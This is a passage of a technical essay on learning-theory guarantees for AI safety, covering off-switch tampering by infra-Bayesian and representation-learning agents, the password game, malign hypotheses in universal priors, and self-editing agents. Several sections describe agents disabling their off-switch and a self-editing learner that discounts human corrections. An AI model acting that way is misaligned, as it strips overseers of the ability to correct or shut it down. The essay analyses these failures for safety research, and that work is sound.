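This time the agent disables the switch. A Bayesian agent that put the chance of immediate shutdown below 1% would leave the switch alone, so worst-case planning makes tampering more likely here. If the agent knows neither the side effects nor the operator's habits, the worst-case value is 0 whether or not it disables the switch, so worst-case planning doesn't favor either choice.

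The second table may be closer to how designers would use the theory. In one of Appel and Kosoy's examples, a household robot describes its own movements with ordinary probabilities but needs credal sets for the people around it, including the person who holds the off-switch, because their behaviour is hard to predict. Designers could change the outcome with Armstrong's correction, which makes shutdown worth as much as running, but the safety would then come from the score, which they would have to get right.

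An infra-Bayesian agent may also lose the caution shown in the first table when it has to learn which hypothesis is true. It is pessimistic about what each hypothesis leaves open, but the algorithms of Kosoy and of Kosoy and Pathak are optimistic about which hypothesis is true. Suppose the agent's hypotheses include one on which disabling the switch could do anything and one on which it has no side effects. The best guaranteed reward is 70 units under the first and 99 under the second, so an optimistic learner acts on the second and disables the switch. If that permanently wrecks its equipment, disabling the switch was a trap, and the theorems don't apply.

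## Guarantees for learners that build their own representation

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave part of the world undescribed, but someone still has to choose the terms it uses to describe the rest. Byrnes's objection concerns learners that choose those terms themselves. Theorists have proved bounds for learners with some of this freedom, but the bounds weaken as the freedom grows.

### Choosing from a list of representations

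Suppose a robot sees only the colour of the wall in front of it, and a door opens if it passes a red wall and then a blue one. The robot can predict when the door will open if its state includes the last two colours, but if its state includes only the current colour, the door seems to open at random. Theorists call a representation Markov if the current state contains everything in the agent's history that helps to predict the next state and reward.

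Ortner, Pirotta and colleagues (2019), in *Regret Bounds for Learning State Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, give the learner a finite list of representations, each of which turns any history into one of finitely many states. They assume that at least one is Markov, and that under it the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes traps. Their algorithm, UCB-MS, applies the optimism of UCB to whole representations:

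1. For each representation, it works out the highest average reward that is plausible given the data so far.
2. It follows the policy that goes with the highest of these figures.
3. If the reward falls too far short of that figure for bad luck to explain under a Markov representation, it crosses the representation off the list.

For a list of N representations, each with S states and A actions, regret over T steps is at most about D·S·√(N·A·T), ignoring constants and logarithms. D is the diameter, the average time the agent needs to travel between the two states hardest to connect. If D is 10, S is 20 and A is 4, the bound for a thousand representations exceeds all the reward at stake for the first 160 million steps. For a million representations, it exceeds all the reward at stake for the first 160 billion steps.

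Lists can easily be much longer than that. An agent that can include or leave out each of a hundred details has more than 10^30 possible representations, and Kosoy expects a realistic agent to have vastly more. A bound that grew only with the logarithm of N would cut the 160 billion steps to about 2 million, but Ortner and colleagues don't know whether one is possible.

UCB-MS keeps using a non-Markov representation for as long as it earns as much reward as a Markov one would. An agent could therefore have low regret even though its representation omits its off-switch. The regret bound limits how much reward such an agent loses by disabling the switch, but the agent may be unable to tell that it has done so.

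### Learning features

A learner has more freedom if it can fit its own features to the data. Much of the theory concerns low-rank environments. Imagine a robot whose camera can produce endless different images. Each action leads to one of ten kinds of situation, and each kind produces its own range of images. The probability of seeing image x′ after taking action a at image x is then

P(x′ | x, a) = φ₁(x, a)·μ₁(x′) + … + φ_d(x, a)·μ_d(x′),

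with d = 10. Here φ₁ is the probability that the action leads to the first kind of situation, and μ₁ is the probability that this kind of situation produces image x′. If the robot knew the features φ, it could describe any image and action with ten numbers. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2020), in *FLAMBE*, show that the formula covers much more than this example, because φ and μ can also be negative. Some environments that fit it with few features would need exponentially many kinds of situation.

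The FLAMBE algorithm starts with a finite class of candidates for φ and another for μ, and Agarwal and colleagues assume that the true functions are among them. They prove that some such assumption is necessary, because low rank alone can't give a guarantee that is independent of the number of possible images. But the amount of data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so squaring the number of candidates only doubles the data.

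FLAMBE explores without any reward. It learns a model whose one-step predictions have an average error of at most ε under every policy, including one that goes straight to the off-switch. If some policy reaches the switch half the time, the model's average error there is at most 2ε. Under an ordinary PAC guarantee, the model could be entirely wrong about the switch if the training data rarely included it. However, FLAMBE's agent learns by visiting such places and trying actions there, and it relies on a reset after every episode.

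Later algorithms need far less data. REP-UCB, from *Representation Learning for Online and Offline RL in Low-rank MDPs* (2021), uses the reward to decide where to explore. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Computational Barrier*, list the known bounds and improve on them with an algorithm called Opt-AC. The last column below gives the number of samples for ten-step episodes (H), four actions, ten features, a million candidate models and an ε of 0.1, ignoring constants and most logarithms:

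| Algorithm | How the bound grows | Samples in this example |
|---|---|---|
| FLAMBE (2020) | H²²d⁷A⁹/ε¹⁰ | 4 × 10^45 |
| REP-UCB (2021) | H⁷d⁴A²/ε² | 2 × 10^15 |
| RAFFLE (2023) | H⁵d⁴A²/ε² | 2 × 10^13 |
| Opt-AC (2026) | H⁵d³A²/ε² | 2 × 10^12 |
| Minimum for any algorithm | HdA/ε² | 40,000 |

The number of features, the length of an episode and the set of candidate functions stay fixed, so the learner can discover which candidate is right but can't add new ones.

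### A separate requirement for the off-switch

In *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) add a second score that the agent must keep above a threshold while it maximizes reward. For an off-switch, designers could give a point for every step on which the switch works and require an average of 9.9 points per ten-step episode. Liu and colleagues prove that over K rounds, both the lost reward and the total shortfall on the second score grow at most as K^(3/4). These are the first sublinear bounds for this problem when the features are unknown.

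The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because a surplus in one round can cancel a shortfall in another. An agent could leave the switch working for 99 episodes, disable it throughout the hundredth, and still average exactly 9.9 points. The bounds also leave out much of the agent's exploration. For each ten-step episode that counts, the algorithm runs all or part of twenty more that end in a random action and don't count. If disabling the switch is one of four available actions, the agent will disable it in a quarter of the runs that end within reach of it.

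With ten features, four actions and an available policy that beats the threshold by 1 point, the bound on the shortfall is uninformative for roughly the first 10^19 rounds. The threshold here has to be lower than 9.9, since ten is the maximum. Liu and colleagues also state that the guarantee doesn't apply if the true features aren't in the candidate class.

### When good features don't make planning easy

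An agent can have good features and still be unable to compute a good policy. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, study environments where the best achievable reward from any state is a weighted sum of d known features. When there are few actions, a polynomial amount of data is enough to find a good policy. But earlier work proved that no algorithm can find one in polynomial time unless NP = RP, which would mean that randomized algorithms could quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

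The proof encodes a logic puzzle called 3-SAT in the environment. Each state assigns true or false to the puzzle's variables, each action flips a variable, and the reward depends on finding an assignment that satisfies every clause. An agent that could reliably do well quickly could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

Kane and colleagues went further and proved that the time needed grows exponentially, roughly as e^(d^(1/4)) when the horizon is at least as large as d. They assumed a randomized version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to which 3-SAT takes exponential time. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms that refute the hypothesis, so the exponential bound is now unproven, as are any bounds that *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability* (2025) derives from the same assumption. The result that assumes NP ≠ RP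 still stands, as do Kosoy and Pathak's NP-hardness results for infra-Bayesian learners.

The exponential bound may still hold in a slightly weaker form. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many such bounds still hold, with slightly smaller exponents, under a conjecture from 1990 called the Satisfiability Hypothesis. The paper doesn't list the bound for reinforcement learning, but that bound's proof also starts from 3-SAT, so the same reasoning suggests that it holds if 1/4 is replaced with any smaller number.

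The refutation also makes no difference to any agent anyone could build. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type can't beat the older ones on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2^6000 variables.

### Universal classes and the password game

If the hypothesis class contains every computable environment, the designer only has to choose a programming language and give shorter programs more weight, without listing representations or features in advance. Inq and the other asymptotically optimal agents work with such classes, but their guarantees hold only in the limit.

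A learner that only predicts can do much better. Let P be the true hypothesis, w its initial weight, and Q the learner's prediction, which averages over all hypotheses. Since P contributes w·P(x) to that average, Q(x) is at least w·P(x) for any sequence x, and so

log₂(P(x)/Q(x)) ≤ log₂(1/w).

The left side is the total number of bits by which the learner predicts worse than the true hypothesis would. If the shortest program for the true hypothesis is K bits long, w is about 2^(−K), so the total is at most about K bits, however long the learner runs. The learner therefore learns a simple true hypothesis quickly, even though the class is infinite.

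Kosoy's password game shows that there is no similar bound on an agent's regret that grows with K instead of the size of the class. An agent sits at a terminal with two keys, 0 and 1, and has to enter a secret password of n + 1 bits. If it gets the password wrong, it starts again. If it gets it right, it earns 1 unit per step for as long as it keeps pressing 0. The environment has no traps, its description is only about n bits long, and an agent that knows the password can get from any state to any other in about n + 1 steps. But an agent without the password has to guess, which takes about 2^n attempts on average.

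Guessing a 40-bit password at one keystroke per second takes about 700,000 years on average. A regret bound of K·D·√T for such environments would allow at most 1.6 billion units of regret over a trillion steps. But the agent has only about a 2% chance of finding the password in that time, so its expected regret is nearly a trillion. If the power of T is below 1, a long enough password breaks the bound whatever the powers of K and D.

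A universal class contains environments with passwords of every length. Any valid regret bound for the whole class is therefore close to the maximum possible regret, however long the agent runs, and R/Δ places no limit on tampering. The combination locks described earlier were hard for a learner that competed with a class of policies and did not assume it had a correct model. Here the bound is uninformative even though the agent's class contains the true environment and that environment is simple.

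Kosoy hopes for a regret bound that separates structured information from random information, though she has proposed this as a research problem, not a theorem. The rules of the terminal are structured, so an agent can learn them from evidence, while the password is random and has to be guessed. Regret could then grow polynomially with the number of structured bits and exponentially only with the number of random ones, so an environment with a thousand structured bits and five random bits would be manageable.

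Other theorists make assumptions that exclude password games. Ronca and De Giacomo study learners that have to infer a finite set of hidden states from their history, and they assume that an agent acting at random has a good chance of reaching every state. An agent guessing the 40-bit password at random has about a one in a trillion chance of success per attempt.

### What is proved about deep networks

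Deep networks learn their own features in practice, so a good theory of them might replace the fixed lists. Feder, Urbanke and Fogel (2025), in *The Universality Lens*, explain how a network with far more parameters than training examples can still learn well. Their learner averages the predictions of all possible parameter settings, weighted by how well each fits the data. After n observations, its excess loss per prediction is at most

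ε² + (1/n)·log₂(1/w),

where w is now the share of parameter settings that predict within ε² of the truth. Even if that share is only 2^(−1000), the second term is just 0.01 bits after 100,000 observations. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula. In a large network, a great many settings compute nearly the same simple function, so simple functions have a large share and need little data.

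This is still far from a regret bound for an agent. Ordinary training produces one parameter setting, not an average over all of them. Feder and colleagues suggest approximating the average by training several networks with a noisy version of the usual method. They also assume that some setting of the network matches the truth exactly. Applying the bound to a particular task would also require knowing w.

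Most importantly, their learner only predicts, and good prediction doesn't imply low regret. In the password game, a learner that always predicts "wrong password" is almost never mistaken, but an agent with those beliefs gets almost no reward.

Kosoy has pointed to a related result by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and colleagues, which shows that a three-layer network can learn anything that a similar network with sufficiently smooth units can express. This result is also about learning from a fixed set of data. The UK AI Security Institute writes that researchers still lack a concise theory that predicts what a given training run will produce. It also lists as an open question whether there is a provable limit on how fast a network loses its safety constraints during further training.

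Even theorists who prove bounds for learned features run experiments with algorithms that their theorems don't cover. Liu and colleagues analyse an algorithm that searches for the worst-case error of each candidate representation. In their experiments, they replaced that search with a network trained to predict the next state, and they note that the theorem doesn't apply to this version.

### Learning by running programs

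Byrnes expects proofs about concept-inventing learners to be full of discussion of deception and off-switches. None of the proofs about learned features discusses either, but they aren't counterexamples, because they skip the step that worries him, which is finding the features. FLAMBE's guarantee assumes a subroutine that, given the data, returns the candidate features under which those data are most probable.

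Byrnes's argument about trial and error in thought concerns this search when there are far too many candidates to check. If a trained system did the searching and had its own reasons to return a different candidate, the assumption that the search is reliable would be false and the bound would no longer apply. The theorems show that Byrnes is wrong about learners that pick from a fixed class with a reliable search procedure, but they do not settle whether he is right about other learners.

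Kosoy's formal answer is a model that she first called Turing reinforcement learning. Besides acting on the world, the agent can run any program and observe the output. For example, an agent helping to invent a microscope might run a program that traces light through a lens. The agent learns about computations much as it learns about the world, and its beliefs about the two can depend on each other. Kosoy now calls such agents metacognitive agents, because "reinforcement learning" suggests an environment without traps.

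In one version, the agent's prior is a program that the agent doesn't have enough computing power to run in full. As it learns more facts about computations, it gets better at working out what the prior implies and how to act on it. It might also learn how to improve its own learning algorithm. Kosoy assumes that running most programs causes no irreversible harm, so the agent can experiment freely with them while still acting carefully in the world. This assumption seems reasonable for a program that traces light rays, but it is less reasonable for one that is itself a capable planner, which is the case Byrnes has in mind.

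Theorists have so far proved only possible components of such a guarantee. Their algorithms can learn an unknown finite-state machine from a manageable number of questions of two kinds: what the machine does with a given input, and where a proposed model of it is wrong. A metacognitive agent can answer the first kind by running a program, but it has no general way to answer the second. UK AISI says it knows of no earlier work on a performance bound for agents with such an internal channel.

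The agent would also need a language in which it can describe a rich world and plan quickly. One of Kosoy's candidates builds large environments from small ones, by putting parts that don't interact side by side or by nesting short tasks inside long ones. Ten parts with ten states each have ten billion combined states, but the agent only has to describe a hundred, and once it knows the description it can find the best policy in polynomial time. Finding a prior that is rich enough, allows fast planning and has a regret bound is still on UK AISI's list of open problems.

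### Harmful hypotheses

A universal class also contains hypotheses that nobody would have chosen to include. In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, Kosoy counts such hypotheses as her theory's form of inner misalignment. A hypothesis that predicts an agent's observations by modelling the agent's own universe has to describe the laws of physics and then locate the agent's sensors, which may take a long program. A rival program might instead simulate another universe whose inhabitants deliberately produce the same observations. If they make their output easy to find, the rival program could be shorter and so start with more weight.

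Such a hypothesis could predict perfectly for years and then, at a moment that suits the simulated inhabitants, predict that only disabling the off-switch will prevent a disaster. It is speculative whether any such program would be shorter than an honest one, but a prior over all programs doesn't exclude the possibility.

The bound on prediction limits how many serious mistakes the learner can make. Suppose the true hypothesis has an initial weight of 2^(−1000). Each time the learner gives a probability of only 1 in 1,000 to something that the true hypothesis was sure of, it uses up about 10 of the 1,000 bits of error that the bound allows. It can make about a hundred such mistakes on average over its life, whatever causes them. That would be an excellent record for a weather forecaster, but a single such mistake may be enough to lead an agent to disable its off-switch permanently.

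One defence is to act only where the leading hypotheses agree. Kosoy's delegating agent does this, and she points to *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, which applies the idea to an agent that imitates a person. Suppose one leading hypothesis gives a 90% chance that the person would press key A and a 10% chance of key B, while another gives 60% and 40%. The agent presses A with probability 60% and B with probability 10%, the lower figure in each case. The remaining 30% of the time, it asks the person. As long as the true hypothesis is among the leading ones, no false hypothesis can make the agent more likely to take an action than the person would be.

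This defence doesn't require anyone to recognize a harmful hypothesis or know what its simulated inhabitants want. It works the same way against a hypothesis that is merely mistaken, which supports Kosoy's view that ordinary mathematics can handle the danger. Keeping the true hypothesis among those the agent considers is difficult. If harmful hypotheses start with a million times its weight, the agent has to consider every hypothesis with at least a millionth of the leading weight. With that many hypotheses, some will often disagree, and the agent will have to ask for help much more often.

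Another defence is to change what a hypothesis describes. Kosoy developed infra-Bayesian physicalism for this and related problems. Its hypotheses describe the universe from outside, together with the computations that take place in it, rather than starting from the agent's own stream of observations. Imitating that stream should therefore give a program less of an advantage. Her alignment proposal based on this theory remains hypothetical.

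### Agents that edit their own hypothesis space

So far the learning algorithm has stayed the same, even when the features changed. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) consider agents that can rewrite the algorithm. They point out that a regret bound assumes a particular update rule working on a particular hypothesis class. An agent that can edit either one may no longer meet the theorem's conditions, and regret then "stops binding".

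In their simplest example, a learner responds to two signals, the reward for its task and corrections from people. It finds that corrections tend to lower its reward, so it edits its update rule to give them less weight. If each of ten edits halves that weight, a correction ends up with about a thousandth of its original effect. The learner may still do its task well and pass every test of its current behaviour. People can no longer teach it to stop, even though it hasn't resisted anyone. If the corrections include instructions to shut down, these edits amount to tampering with the off-switch.

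Expanding the hypothesis class can have a similar effect. By the PAC formula from earlier, 369 examples are enough to choose among a million rules with an error rate of 5% and 99% confidence. If the agent extends its class to 2^1000 rules, the formula gives about 14,000 examples. The agent might then learn only a list of exceptions from a few hundred corrections. Wang and colleagues conclude that guarantees of this kind, which apply to any distribution of data, hold only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of every class the agent could reach by editing itself. They propose checking how each edit affects the agent's ability to learn as well as its performance, and reserving part of the agent's capacity for future corrections.

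Their argument shows that a bound for the original learner doesn't automatically cover its successors, but it doesn't rule out a bound that does. A theorist could treat the agent's editing itself as one more action, as Kosoy's metacognitive agents might, and measure regret over the agent's whole life. An edit that made the agent permanently unable to learn would then be a trap, and the known ways of avoiding traps require a mentor or prior knowledge. An edit that only made the agent ignore corrections would count as a loss only if the score depended on those corrections.
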